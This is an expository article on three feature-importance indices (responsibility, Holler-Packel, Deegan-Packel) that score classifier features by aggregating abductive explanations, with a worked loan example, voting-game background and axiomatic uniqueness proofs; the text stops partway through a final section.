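# The responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices over abductive explanations

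## Abductive explanations and why one decision has many

The responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices score how much each input feature matters to a single decision of a classifier. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to give people usable reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) proposed the three together in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. Each index reduces the complete list of abductive explanations of a decision to one number per feature. The names Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel come from older measures of power in voting bodies, and "responsibility" comes from the study of causation.

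Most explanation methods for classifiers either select a set of features that accounts for the output or give every feature a numerical score. Scoring is usually called feature attribution, and the popular tools LIME and SHAP do it by sampling the model's behaviour at many inputs. Abductive explanations select features with a logical guarantee, because they follow from the model itself and involve no sampling. The responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices use these explanations to score features.

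### Sufficient sets

A classifier is a function f that assigns a class to every input. An input gives each of n features a value from that feature's domain. The instance x is the input whose classification needs explaining.

Choose a set S of features, hold them at the values they have in x, and let all the other features range over their domains. If the output never changes, S is a sufficient set. The formal condition is:

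*for every input y, if yᵢ = xᵢ for each feature i in S, then f(y) = f(x).*

"Every input" means every combination of values that the domains allow, including combinations that never occur in practice. The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing them all leaves only x. The empty set is sufficient only when the classifier gives the same output to all inputs. A sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could receive a different output.

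A sufficient set may contain unnecessary features. A feature in the set is critical if the set stops being sufficient without it. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set in which every feature is critical. One can read it as a rule with no unnecessary conditions, of the form "if these features have these values, the output is this class."

The general definition for machine learning comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). The term is borrowed from logic, where abduction means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Other authors call the same object a "prime implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason", and many papers call a sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation".

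### A rejected loan application

Biradar and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A model takes as input an applicant's age, the purpose of the loan, the credit score and the bank balance, and it approves the loan if at least one of four rules holds. The applicant is 22, wants the loan for real estate, has a credit score of 0 and has 50,000 in the bank. No rule holds, so the model rejects the application.

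| Rule | Approve if | Features whose values block the rule here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age below 20 and Purpose is education | Age, Purpose |
| 2 | Age above 30, Purpose is real estate and Credit above 700 | Age, Credit |
| 3 | Credit above 700 and Bank above 300,000 | Credit, Bank |
| 4 | Age above 25 and Bank above 1,000,000 | Age, Bank |

Purpose does not appear in the last column for rule 2 because the applicant wants to buy real estate and so meets that condition.

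A set of fixed features guarantees the rejection exactly when it blocks all four rules. Suppose the set contains Age. Then rules 1, 2 and 4 are blocked and only rule 3 remains open, and either Credit or Bank closes it. This gives {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. Now suppose the set leaves Age out. Rule 1 then needs Purpose, rule 2 needs Credit and rule 4 needs Bank, which gives {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, and this set blocks rule 3 as well. There are no other possibilities, so the rejection has three abductive explanations:

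- {Age, Credit}
- {Age, Bank}
- {Purpose, Credit, Bank}

The first explanation means that this model rejects any 22-year-old with a credit score of 0, whatever the loan's purpose or the applicant's bank balance.

### Irreducible is not the same as smallest

The set {Purpose, Credit, Bank} is an abductive explanation even though a different set of only two features also guarantees the rejection. It qualifies because it is irreducible, meaning that dropping any one of its three features removes the guarantee. A smallest explanation is one with the fewest features of any abductive explanation of the same decision. Every smallest explanation is irreducible, but the loan example shows that an irreducible explanation need not be a smallest one.

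How much this matters in practice depends on the model. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) compares a method that finds smallest explanations with one that stops at an irreducible set, using linear classifiers that can decline to answer. For handwritten digits that the classifier labelled as a 3 or an 8, the smallest explanations averaged about 253 of the 784 pixels and the irreducible ones about 361. On a dataset of sonar readings with 60 features, the averages were 42 and 52. In one of the twenty comparisons, on heart-disease cases that the classifier declined to label, the supposedly smallest sets were larger on average, with 6.84 features against 6.61. That cannot happen if both methods correctly explained the same cases, so readers should treat the exact figures with some caution.

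The gap nearly disappears for decision trees. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report median sizes for both kinds of explanation on twelve datasets, and the medians differ on only one, by a single feature. A procedure that discards features until no more can be removed often finds a smallest explanation for a decision tree, but it isn't guaranteed to. Finding a smallest explanation for a decision tree is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

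### Contrastive explanations and duality

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this output?", but the rejected applicant may prefer to ask what would have to be different. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the output while all other features stay fixed. Formally, some input y agrees with x on every feature outside the set and has f(y) ≠ f(x), and no proper subset has this property.

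The last column of the table gives the contrastive explanations for the loan. To win approval through a rule, the applicant must change every feature that blocks it. Freeing Age and Purpose is enough for rule 1, since the model would approve an 18-year-old who wanted an education loan. The full set of contrastive explanations is {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Credit, Bank}. Two of these, {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}, are also abductive explanations, so fixing both features in either pair guarantees the rejection, while freeing both makes approval possible.

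The families of abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a family contains at least one feature from every member, and it is minimal if removing any feature would break this property. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

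Let S be a sufficient set and C a contrastive explanation. If they shared no feature, one could change the output by varying C while holding S fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. So every sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, let S be any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. The features outside S then contain no complete contrastive explanation, so varying them cannot change the output, and S is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument works with the roles reversed, since freeing C can change the output only if the features left fixed contain no abductive explanation, which requires C to include at least one feature from each.

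Ignatiev and colleagues proved the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations in a different way. They combined the instance's feature values with the statement that the output is different from the actual one, which produces a contradiction. An abductive explanation is a minimal group of values that is enough to produce the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal eliminates it. The duality then follows from a theorem that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s for diagnosing faulty systems.

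We can check the claim on the loan example by finding the minimal sets that share a feature with each of the contrastive explanations {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. If a set contains Age, it already shares a feature with the first two and needs only one of Purpose, Credit or Bank for the third. Without Age, it needs both Credit and Bank. This gives the four pairs found above.

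A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Duality means that defining relevance with contrastive explanations gives the same features. An abductive explanation S is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, so removing a feature i from S leaves at least one of them that S no longer intersects. S intersected that contrastive explanation before, so it must contain i. The same argument with the roles swapped proves the converse. In the loan example, all four features are relevant, even Purpose, which appears in only one abductive and one contrastive explanation.

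### One explanation is too little, and all of them are too many

Suppose the bank shows the rejected applicant only {Age, Credit}. The applicant learns that these two values guarantee rejection, but not whether the bank balance is irrelevant or just as good a ground for rejection as the credit score. A single explanation is therefore not enough to rank a feature it omits against one it contains.

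Biradar and colleagues illustrate this with a second, simpler model that approves anyone over 20 who wants an education loan, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who qualifies on all three grounds has the abductive explanations {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. Someone who sees only {Age, Purpose} could easily conclude that age mattered more than credit, although the credit score alone would have been enough for approval.

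Choosing the shortest explanation helps in that case but not in general. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) describes an income classifier that predicts earnings below 50,000 dollars for a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week. The prediction has two abductive explanations, {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, where Status is marital status. They are equally long, and nothing in their form favours either. Together they show that education is in both explanations, which neither shows alone.

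Showing the whole list of explanations works well enough for four features, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret. Audemard and colleagues prove that this can happen to the smallest explanations as well as to the irreducible ones. It happens, for example, in a tree where the instance passes a series of tests and, at each test but the last, the other branch leads to a single backup feature whose value in the instance gives the same output. At each of these steps, an explanation can fix either the tested feature or the backup feature to guarantee the output. Each step therefore doubles the number of explanations while keeping them all the same length. With 20 such steps and a final test, the tree has 41 features and the instance has 2²⁰ smallest explanations, more than a million.

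Trees learned from real data show similar numbers. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations for one image of a handwritten digit, and two of those they drew differ on many pixels. The counts vary enormously between datasets. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, the median decision had 16 explanations and the largest count was 444. For trees that separate images of 3s from 8s, the median was about 14.8 million. A decision with too many abductive explanations to read can still have a short list of contrastive ones. The median number of contrastive explanations for the same 3-and-8 trees was 62, and for decision trees one can list them all in polynomial time.

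Some of a decision's many explanations may arise only because the features are treated as independent. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Accounting for these constraints would shorten some lists, but the doubling tree has no constraints between its features and still has exponentially many explanations.

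### The same set-up as a voting game

Researchers who study committees and parliaments have long had a similar problem. Many different alliances can carry a vote, and the researchers want a single number for each member's influence. A coalition is any set of players. A simple game sorts coalitions into winning and losing ones, and adding players never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) represents a simple game as a function v that gives each coalition the value 0 or 1 and never decreases as the coalition grows. A power index is a rule that gives each player a number for its influence.

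To translate explanations into a game, we treat each feature as a player and say that a coalition wins if it is a sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, note the properties that make this valid: a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, the full set of features always wins, and the empty set loses as long as the classifier is not constant. The abductive explanations are then the minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of players whose removal from the full set makes the remaining coalition lose.

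The loan game has 16 coalitions, of which seven win: the three abductive explanations, the three sets that add one feature to {Age, Credit} or {Age, Bank}, and the full set. All seven follow from the three abductive explanations, which are the minimal winning coalitions, so these explanations fully determine the game.

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, argue that voting power is the right model for feature importance. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik stated in 1954 that a voter's power depends on the chance of being critical to a winning coalition. The paper adapts this idea so that a feature's importance depends on its chance of being critical to a sufficient set. SHAP is also based on game theory, but it uses a different game, in which the value of a set of fixed features is the model's average output over all the ways of filling in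 the rest.

### From lists to scores

That difference was the immediate motive for the three indices. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values, the quantities SHAP tries to approximate, for small classifiers and compared them with relevance. One of their classifiers has three binary features and outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. For the instance (1, 0, 1) the output is 0 and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, yet the irrelevant feature x₃ has a Shapley value of 1/8. For the instance (1, 1, 1) the feature x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of exactly 0. Shapley values and relevance can therefore disagree even on very simple models, though whether this is a fault in Shapley values depends on accepting relevance as the test of importance. As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva sketched a score, without giving a formula, that ranks features by how often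 they occur in abductive explanations and gives more weight to smaller explanations.

Two groups supplied formulas later in 2023. Biradar and colleagues defined the three indices and derived each from a list of axioms, or properties that a reasonable score should have. Yu and colleagues independently proposed "formal feature attribution", the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature, and a weighted version that accounts for the explanations' size. They focused on approximating these scores when the full list of explanations is infeasible to compute. Their two scores are the same as the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, up to division by the total number of explanations.

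Earlier work had already counted explanations. Audemard and colleagues defined the same share in 2021 as "explanatory importance" and used it to draw heat maps of digit images. Biradar and colleagues trace the Holler-Packel count to a 2020 heuristic called the "hit rate".

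## The responsibility index: scoring by the smallest explanation

The responsibility index scores a feature by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains it. Let k(i) be the number of features in that explanation. The score is:

*ρ(i) = 1/k(i) if feature i belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and ρ(i) = 0 otherwise.*

Biradar and colleagues write the responsibility index as the maximum of 1/|S| over all abductive explanations S that contain i. This gives the same number, because 1/|S| is largest when S is smallest.

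The loan applicant's rejection has the explanations {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. Age, Credit and Bank each belong to a pair, so each scores 1/2. Purpose appears only in the set of three, so it scores 1/3.

### Reading a score

A score of 1 means that the feature's value guarantees the output by itself. A score of 1/2 means that one other feature must be fixed along with it to guarantee the output, and a score of 1/10 means that nine others must be.

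This reading works only for irreducible guarantees. In the simpler loan model, where a credit score above 700 is enough for approval, suppose the form also included the applicant's shoe size. Credit score and shoe size would together be a sufficient set of two features, even though shoe size adds nothing. If sets did not have to be irreducible, every irrelevant feature could get a fairly high score this way. Equivalently, k(i) is the size of the smallest sufficient set in which i is critical. This set must be irreducible, because removing an unnecessary feature would leave a smaller sufficient set in which i was still critical.

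A feature can score high even when changing it alone would not change the output. In the simpler loan model, Credit has a responsibility index of 1, but the applicant who qualifies on all three grounds would still get the loan with a credit score of 0 because the bank balance is also enough. Conversely, if a decision's only explanation contains ten features, each scores only 1/10, even though each can be changed on its own in a way that alters the output.

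### What the maximum leaves out

The formula uses only the size of the smallest explanation, so the number of explanations and any larger explanations have no effect.

The doubling tree has more than a million smallest explanations, each with 21 features. The feature in the final test belongs to all of them, and every other feature belongs to half. All 41 features still score 1/21, because the responsibility index doesn't count how many explanations contain a feature.

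Biradar and colleagues give a smaller case by changing the loan model. The new model approves applicants under 20 who have more than 25,000 in the bank, and anyone with more than 100,000 in the bank and a credit score above 700. It still rejects the 22-year-old, but the rejection now has only two explanations, {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. Purpose falls to 0. Credit and Bank have each lost an explanation but stay at 1/2. Age also stays at 1/2, even though it is now in every explanation and changing it to 18 would be enough to get the loan approved. Under the original model, no change to age alone would have been enough.

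Létoffé and colleagues constructed an example to show that scoring by the smallest explanation can rank features in the wrong order. Features 1 and 8 form an explanation of size two. Feature 2 appears in ten explanations of size three, one for each pair of features from 3 to 7. (The printed list repeats one triple and omits another, but the intended list is clear.) Features 1 and 8 therefore score 1/2 and feature 2 scores 1/3, although Létoffé and colleagues consider it clear that feature 2 matters more than feature 1. The example shows that responsibility is a poor measure of how widely a feature appears in the explanations for a decision. It is less damaging to the index if the aim is to find the smallest explanation, since features 1 and 8 form that explanation.

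### A coarse scale with frequent ties

With n features, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. The gap between consecutive scores shrinks from 0.5 between 1 and 1/2 to less than 0.003 between 1/20 and 1/21. If a decision's smallest explanation has 253 pixels, the average in Fernandes and Rocha's digit experiment, no pixel can score above 0.004.

Ties for first place are almost unavoidable. If the smallest explanation of a decision has m features, each receives the top score of 1/m. A feature can rank first alone only when it guarantees the output by itself and no other feature does.

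Ties for first place were common in one of Biradar and colleagues' experiments. They built a classifier for the COMPAS data that relies on race for most inputs and on two artificial features for the rest. By responsibility, race ranked first in 92.1% of decisions and each artificial feature in 60.1%. These shares add up to 212%, so on average at least two features shared first place.

An earlier paper, *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021), applied the same formula to contrastive explanations instead of abductive ones. It reports the scores for a 49-year-old self-employed man whom a decision tree predicts to earn more than 50,000 dollars. Seven of the eight features with a score above zero are tied at 1/2. Age and employment type form a contrastive explanation, so changing both can reverse the prediction. Age and capital gains have the same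 scores but do not form one. So the top two features may or may not form a contrastive explanation, depending on how the software breaks ties.

The loan has the same problem. Credit and Bank both score 1/2, but fixing both does not guarantee rejection, because rule 1 can still apply. Each gets its score from an explanation that pairs it with Age, and the only explanation that contains both also contains Purpose. Tied features may share no explanation. If a decision's explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, all four features score 1/2, but no explanation contains both 1 and 3. When exactly k features share the top score and that score is 1/k, they must together form an explanation, because any smallest explanation has k members, each with that score.

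### The five axioms

Biradar and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it is the only aggregator with five particular properties. An aggregator is a rule that gives each feature a number using only the list of abductive explanations. In the table, β(i; x, f) is the score aggregator β gives feature i when model f classifies instance x, and k(i; x, f) is the size of the smallest explanation containing i.

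| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Size Monotonicity | A relevant feature with a smaller smallest explanation never scores lower, and equal sizes give equal scores | If k(i; x, f) ≤ k(i; y, h), then β(i; x, f) ≥ β(i; y, h) |
| Unit Efficiency | A feature that is an explanation by itself scores 1 | If {i} is an abductive explanation, then β(i; x, f) = 1 |
| Contraction | Merging relevant features into one never yields more than the sum of their scores, and yields exactly the sum if the merged set is a smallest explanation for each of its members | β([T]) ≤ Σ β(i) over i in T, with equality in the stated case |
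| Symmetry | Renaming or reordering the features does not affect their scores | β(π(i); πx, πf) = β(i; x, f) for every permutation π |
| Null Feature | An irrelevant feature scores 0 | If no abductive explanation contains i, then β(i; x, f) = 0 |

Monotonicity compares two decisions, possibly by different models. The equal-size case follows from applying the inequality in both directions. In Contraction, a single feature [T] replaces the set of features T. Fixing or freeing [T] means fixing or freeing every feature in T.

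Null Feature requires irrelevant features to score 0, but it allows relevant features to score 0 too. The responsibility formula gives every relevant feature a nonzero score, because 1/k is never 0. Létoffé and colleagues consider it mandatory for any measure of feature importance to give nonzero scores to all relevant features and only to those.

Létoffé and colleagues also list responsibility among the indices that violate symmetry. This does not contradict Biradar and colleagues, who use the word for a different property. Létoffé and colleagues call two features symmetric if replacing one with the other never changes the value of a coalition, and they require symmetric features to have equal scores. They test this on a generalised formula that takes the explanations from the classifier but lets any function assign values to coalitions. For their counterexample, they choose a function that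 treats two features alike even though only one of them belongs to an explanation. The original index cannot fail this way, because its values also come from the explanations. Two interchangeable features then have smallest explanations of the same size, so their scores are equal.

### Why only one formula satisfies all five

Let β be any aggregator that satisfies the axioms. Every irrelevant feature scores 0 by Null Feature. Now take a relevant feature i, and let T be a smallest explanation containing i, with k members.

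Let h be a second model that outputs 1 if an input agrees with x on every feature in T and 0 otherwise. Then T is the only abductive explanation for x under h. The smallest explanation containing i has k members under both f and h, so i has the same score in both by Minimum Size Monotonicity. The members of T are interchangeable under h, so they all have the same score by Symmetry, and renaming the features gives the same score for any other set of size k. The score of a relevant feature therefore depends only on the size k of the smallest explanation containing it, and can be written as g(k).

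Unit Efficiency gives g(1) = 1. For larger k, we merge all the members of T under h into one feature [T]. Since T is the only explanation, it is a smallest explanation for each of its members. By the equality case of Contraction, the score of [T] is therefore the sum of its members' scores, k·g(k). But [T] alone guarantees the output, so Unit Efficiency sets its score at 1. Hence g(k) = 1/k.

Biradar and colleagues present this as an induction on the number of explanations, though the argument goes directly from many explanations to one. That step, from f to h, discards everything except the smallest size, and only Minimum Size Monotonicity permits it. Anyone who shares Létoffé and colleagues' view of feature 2 should reject this axiom, because it requires a feature in ten explanations of size three to score the same as a feature in only one. The uniqueness theorem assumes the axiom, so it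 does not answer their example.

### The ranking and the numbers have separate grounds

Many formulas, such as 1/k², give the same ranking as 1/k. The table applies three formulas to the loan and then tests Contraction by merging Age and Credit. Age and Credit together guarantee the rejection, so Unit Efficiency requires the merged feature to score 1. The pair is also a smallest explanation containing Age and a smallest explanation containing Credit, so Contraction requires their separate scores to add up to exactly 1.

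| Formula | Age, Credit and Bank | Purpose | Age plus Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.500 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 1/k² | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.500 |
| 1/√k | 0.707 | 0.577 | 1.414 |

The formulas 1/k, 1/k² and 1/√k all satisfy Minimum Size Monotonicity, Unit Efficiency, Symmetry and Null Feature. With 1/k², merging features whose scores total 0.5 can give a score of 1, which violates the inequality in Contraction. With 1/√k, the inequality holds but the equality fails. Minimum Size Monotonicity therefore determines the order of the features, while Contraction determines the choice of 1/k over the alternatives. Unit Efficiency only sets the scale, and without it any positive multiple of 1/k would satisfy the remaining axioms.

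Minimum Size Monotonicity forbids ranking features in the wrong order but allows ties, so a score of 1 for every relevant feature would satisfy it. The equality in Contraction also excludes that formula. A stricter monotonicity axiom, under which a smaller explanation must produce a higher score, would guarantee the ranking without Contraction.

### How convincing is Contraction?

If a decision's only explanation is {a, b, c}, each feature scores 1/3. Merging a and b into one feature leaves an explanation with two members, the merged feature and c, so the merged feature scores 1/2. This is less than 2/3, the sum of the separate scores of a and b, so the inequality is strict in this case.

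In general, merging t members of an explanation of size k leaves an explanation of size k − t + 1. The t members each scored at least 1/k before the merger, so it is enough to show that:

*1/(k − t + 1) ≤ t/k.*

Multiplying out and rearranging turns this into (t − 1)(k − t) ≥ 0, which is true whenever t lies between 1 and k. With k = 3 and t = 2, for example, the product is 1. It is 0 only when t = 1 and nothing has merged, or when t = k and the whole explanation has merged. The argument also works when the merged features belong to several explanations. The smallest explanation that contains the merged feature traces back to an explanation of the original decision that contains some of the merged features. The inequality applies to those features, and the scores of the others can only increase the sum.

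Merging features is realistic because software often splits a category such as marital status into several yes-or-no columns, and an analyst may want one score for the whole attribute. Contraction ensures that this score is no higher than the sum of the columns' scores. Biradar and colleagues defend the axiom as a limit on how much combining features can raise their total score.

That defence supports only the inequality, but the proof needs the equality. The inequality keeps scores from falling below 1/k, so 1/√k also satisfies it. Reaching exactly 1/k requires the further assumption that a joint guarantee is worth 1 in total and that its members divide this amount. This is a natural convention for a decision with one explanation, but it is harder to interpret when explanations overlap. The four loan scores add up to 11/6, which does not correspond to any amount that the features could be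 dividing.

Merging a and b also raises c's score from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Contraction places no limit on this change. Naudot and colleagues warn that regrouping the players creates a different game, so scores from different groupings "are not directly comparable". Contraction compares such scores. It is well defined as a condition on formulas, but it assumes that 1/2 for a grouped feature and 2/3 for its separate parts are amounts on a common scale.

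Voting theorists have long studied mergers and have not settled on Contraction's inequality as a requirement. A decision with one explanation corresponds to a vote that needs the agreement of all the explanation's members. For such unanimous votes, *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that k merged players out of n have a Shapley-Shubik power of 1/(n − k + 1), the same expression as in the inequality above, so they lose power by merging. In other games, merging can increase players' power. If any two of three players can win, each has a Shapley-Shubik power of 1/3, but two who merge can win alone, which raises their combined power from 2/3 to 1.

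A player's Banzhaf value is the share of coalitions of the other players that lose without that player and win with that player. Ehud Lehrer's 1988 characterisation of the value uses several axioms, including 2-efficiency, under which two players who merge receive exactly the sum of their separate values. In *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2010) showed that some of Lehrer's axioms were redundant and examined what 2-efficiency implies about symmetry. In the example with {a, b, c}, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and the merged pair has 1/2. Superadditivity, a weaker axiom from the same literature, requires that merging two players never reduce their total, which is the reverse of Contraction's inequality. The responsibility index violates superadditivity in this example because merging reduces the pair's total from 2/3 to 1/2.

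Adopting Contraction is therefore a choice between reasonable conventions, and it matters much less than adopting Minimum Size Monotonicity. Someone who rejects Contraction can still rank the features by their scores and recover the size of the smallest explanation from each score. But they would have no basis for treating the scores as quantities, for example by concluding that Age was one and a half times as important as Purpose in the loan's rejection.

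## The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices: counting explanations and splitting credit

The responsibility index does not depend on how many explanations contain a feature. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both count those explanations. For each explanation, Holler-Packel gives every feature in it a full point, while Deegan-Packel splits one point equally among them.

### From winning coalitions to explanations

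Both indices come from the study of voting, where researchers wanted to know how much a voter could expect to gain from being on the winning side. The Deegan-Packel index dates from 1978 and treats a win as a prize that the winners divide. Freixas and Pons identify its three assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, all of them are equally likely, and their members share the prize equally. The title of Deegan and Packel (1983), *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils*, refers to the first and third assumptions. A player's index is their expected share of the prize.

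Manfred Holler proposed a different index in 1982, and he and Packel gave it axioms in 1983. Holler treated the prize as a public good, such as a law that every member of the coalition wanted. Each member enjoys all of it, however many others there are, so the index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain the player without dividing credit among their members.

The assumptions need new justifications when the players are features, because the original justifications assume players who want a prize. Restricting the indices to minimal winning coalitions means that only abductive explanations earn credit. A politician might leave out an unnecessary partner to keep a larger share. With a classifier, a non-minimal sufficient set can be ignored because at least one of its features adds nothing to the guarantee.

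The equal-likelihood assumption is harder to translate. A vote produces one winning coalition, but all of a decision's explanations hold at once, so there is no random event to assign probabilities to. The assumption becomes a choice to give every explanation the same weight. It can be taken literally only if we imagine a reader who receives a single explanation drawn at random. The assumption is optional even in voting, since Packel and Deegan (1980), in *An axiomated family of power indices for simple n-person games*, let the probabilities of the minimal winning coalitions vary and obtained a family of indices.

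The logic of explanations does not settle whether the members of an explanation should split credit equally or each receive full credit. Every member is critical, meaning that the guarantee fails if any one is missing. This supports an equal split, because there is no reason to credit one member more than another, but it also supports full credit, because the whole guarantee depends on each member.

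Biradar and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that Datta and colleagues suggested using the Deegan-Packel index on classifiers in 2016, before either of the papers that developed the idea. The suggestion was in an appendix to a paper that otherwise argued for the Shapley value.

### The formulas and their scales

Let M be the list of all abductive explanations of a decision, M(i) the explanations that contain feature i, and |S| the number of features in an explanation S. The Holler-Packel index is:

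*η(i) = |M(i)|, the number of explanations that contain i.*

The Deegan-Packel index is:

*φ(i) = the sum of 1/|S| over all explanations S in M(i).*

The loan rejection has the explanations {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. Age belongs to two of them, so its Holler-Packel index is 2. Each of those two explanations has two members, so Age's Deegan-Packel index is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Credit also belongs to two explanations, but one of them has three members, so Credit's Deegan-Packel index is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

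| Score | Age | Credit | Bank | Purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| FFA | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/3 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 1/9 | 1 |

Formal feature attribution (FFA) is the Holler-Packel index divided by the number of explanations, and weighted FFA is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the same number. FFA is the probability that a randomly drawn explanation contains a given feature. If we then draw a feature at random from that explanation, weighted FFA is the probability that it is the given one.

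Yu and colleagues recommend FFA partly because a non-expert can understand it as the percentage of explanations that use a feature. Their income classifier has the explanations {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, so Education scores 100%, while Hours and Status each score 50%. They introduced weighted FFA to meet the objection that a feature in many explanations of size two arguably matters more than a feature in equally many explanations of size ten. These two features have the same FFA score, but the first feature's weighted FFA score is five times the second's.

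Weighted FFA always sums to 1 because each explanation contributes one point and the total is divided by the number of explanations. FFA sums to the average size of the explanations, which is 7/3 for the loan. Dividing by the number of explanations doesn't change the ranking or proportions within one decision, but it affects comparisons between decisions. Under the changed loan model, only {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank} remain. Age still has a Holler-Packel index of 2 because it appears in as many explanations as before, but its FFA rises from 2/3 to 1 because it now appears in all of them.

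A third scale appears in published tables. Biradar and colleagues report a Holler-Packel index of 0.25 and a Deegan-Packel index of 0.125 for Age in the loan example, although their formulas give 2 and 1. They divide these values by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of feature sets that contain a given feature, which is 8 when n = 4. They explain in their 2021 paper that this keeps the scores between 0 and 1 and follows the practice for other power indices.

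This scale is a poor choice for comparing models. If the bank adds the applicant's shoe size to the form and the model ignores it, the explanations stay the same, but n rises to 5 and every score halves. The scores also shrink towards 0 as models gain features, because no explanation contains another, which limits how many can share a feature. With 20 features, at most 92,378 explanations can share one, so no Holler-Packel score on this scale can exceed 0.18.

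### One proof for both indices

A 2020 paper used a "hit rate" heuristic for naive Bayes and other linear classifiers. Biradar and colleagues justify this heuristic with a uniqueness theorem for the Holler-Packel index, and they prove a corresponding theorem for the Deegan-Packel index.

Each theorem uses four axioms. Symmetry and Null Feature are the same as for the responsibility index: renaming features does not affect their scores, and irrelevant features score 0. The third axiom is Minimal Monotonicity. Let M(i; x, f) be the explanations that contain i when model f classifies instance x, and let β be an aggregator. The axiom requires:

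*if M(i; x, f) ⊆ M(i; y, h), then β(i; x, f) ≤ β(i; y, h), with equal scores if the two families are the same.*

A feature that gains explanations and loses none therefore never scores lower. The equality condition is the stronger part because it makes a feature's score depend only on the explanations that contain it, so adding or removing explanations without the feature doesn't change its score.

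Minimal Monotonicity does not require a feature to score higher just because it appears in more explanations. Suppose feature 1 appears only in the explanation {1, 2} in one decision, and in {1, 3} and {1, 4} in another. Neither family of explanations includes the other, so the axiom does not determine in which decision feature 1 scores higher.

The fourth axiom, C-Efficiency, requires all the features' scores to sum to a given total C. The two theorems differ only in the value of C.

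| Index | Required total | In the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | The sum of the sizes of all explanations | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Deegan-Packel | The number of explanations | 3 |

Both indices satisfy their four axioms. To prove that no other aggregator does, let β satisfy the axioms with one of these totals. The proof is by induction on the number of explanations.

Suppose a decision has only one explanation, T. Features outside T score 0 by Null Feature, and the members of T have equal scores by Symmetry. The Holler-Packel scores must sum to |T|, so each member scores 1. The Deegan-Packel scores must sum to 1, so each member scores 1/|T|.

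Now suppose a decision has several explanations and the result holds for every decision with fewer. Let i be a relevant feature missing from at least one explanation. We can build another model that gives the original output exactly when the input agrees with x on every feature of some explanation in M(i). The explanations for x under this model are exactly those in M(i), so by Minimal Monotonicity, i has the same score under both models. Since x has fewer explanations under the new model, the induction hypothesis determines that score.

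Only the features that belong to every explanation are left. Swapping two of them leaves the list of explanations unchanged, so Symmetry makes their scores equal. We know all the other scores and the required total, so we can subtract those scores from the total and divide the remainder equally among these features. The result must agree with the index, because the index also satisfies the axioms.

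We can apply these steps to Credit in the loan decision. Its score depends only on the explanations {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, so we can calculate it in a decision that has just these two. Age belongs only to the first, and Purpose and Bank belong only to the second. The Deegan-Packel scores add up to 2. Age scores 1/2 and Purpose and Bank score 1/3 each, so Credit scores 5/6. The Holler-Packel scores add up to 5, and the other three features score 1 each, so Credit scores 2.

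### The total decides the index

The obvious objection is that the total required by the axiom is the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so the axiom can hardly be an independent reason for the index.

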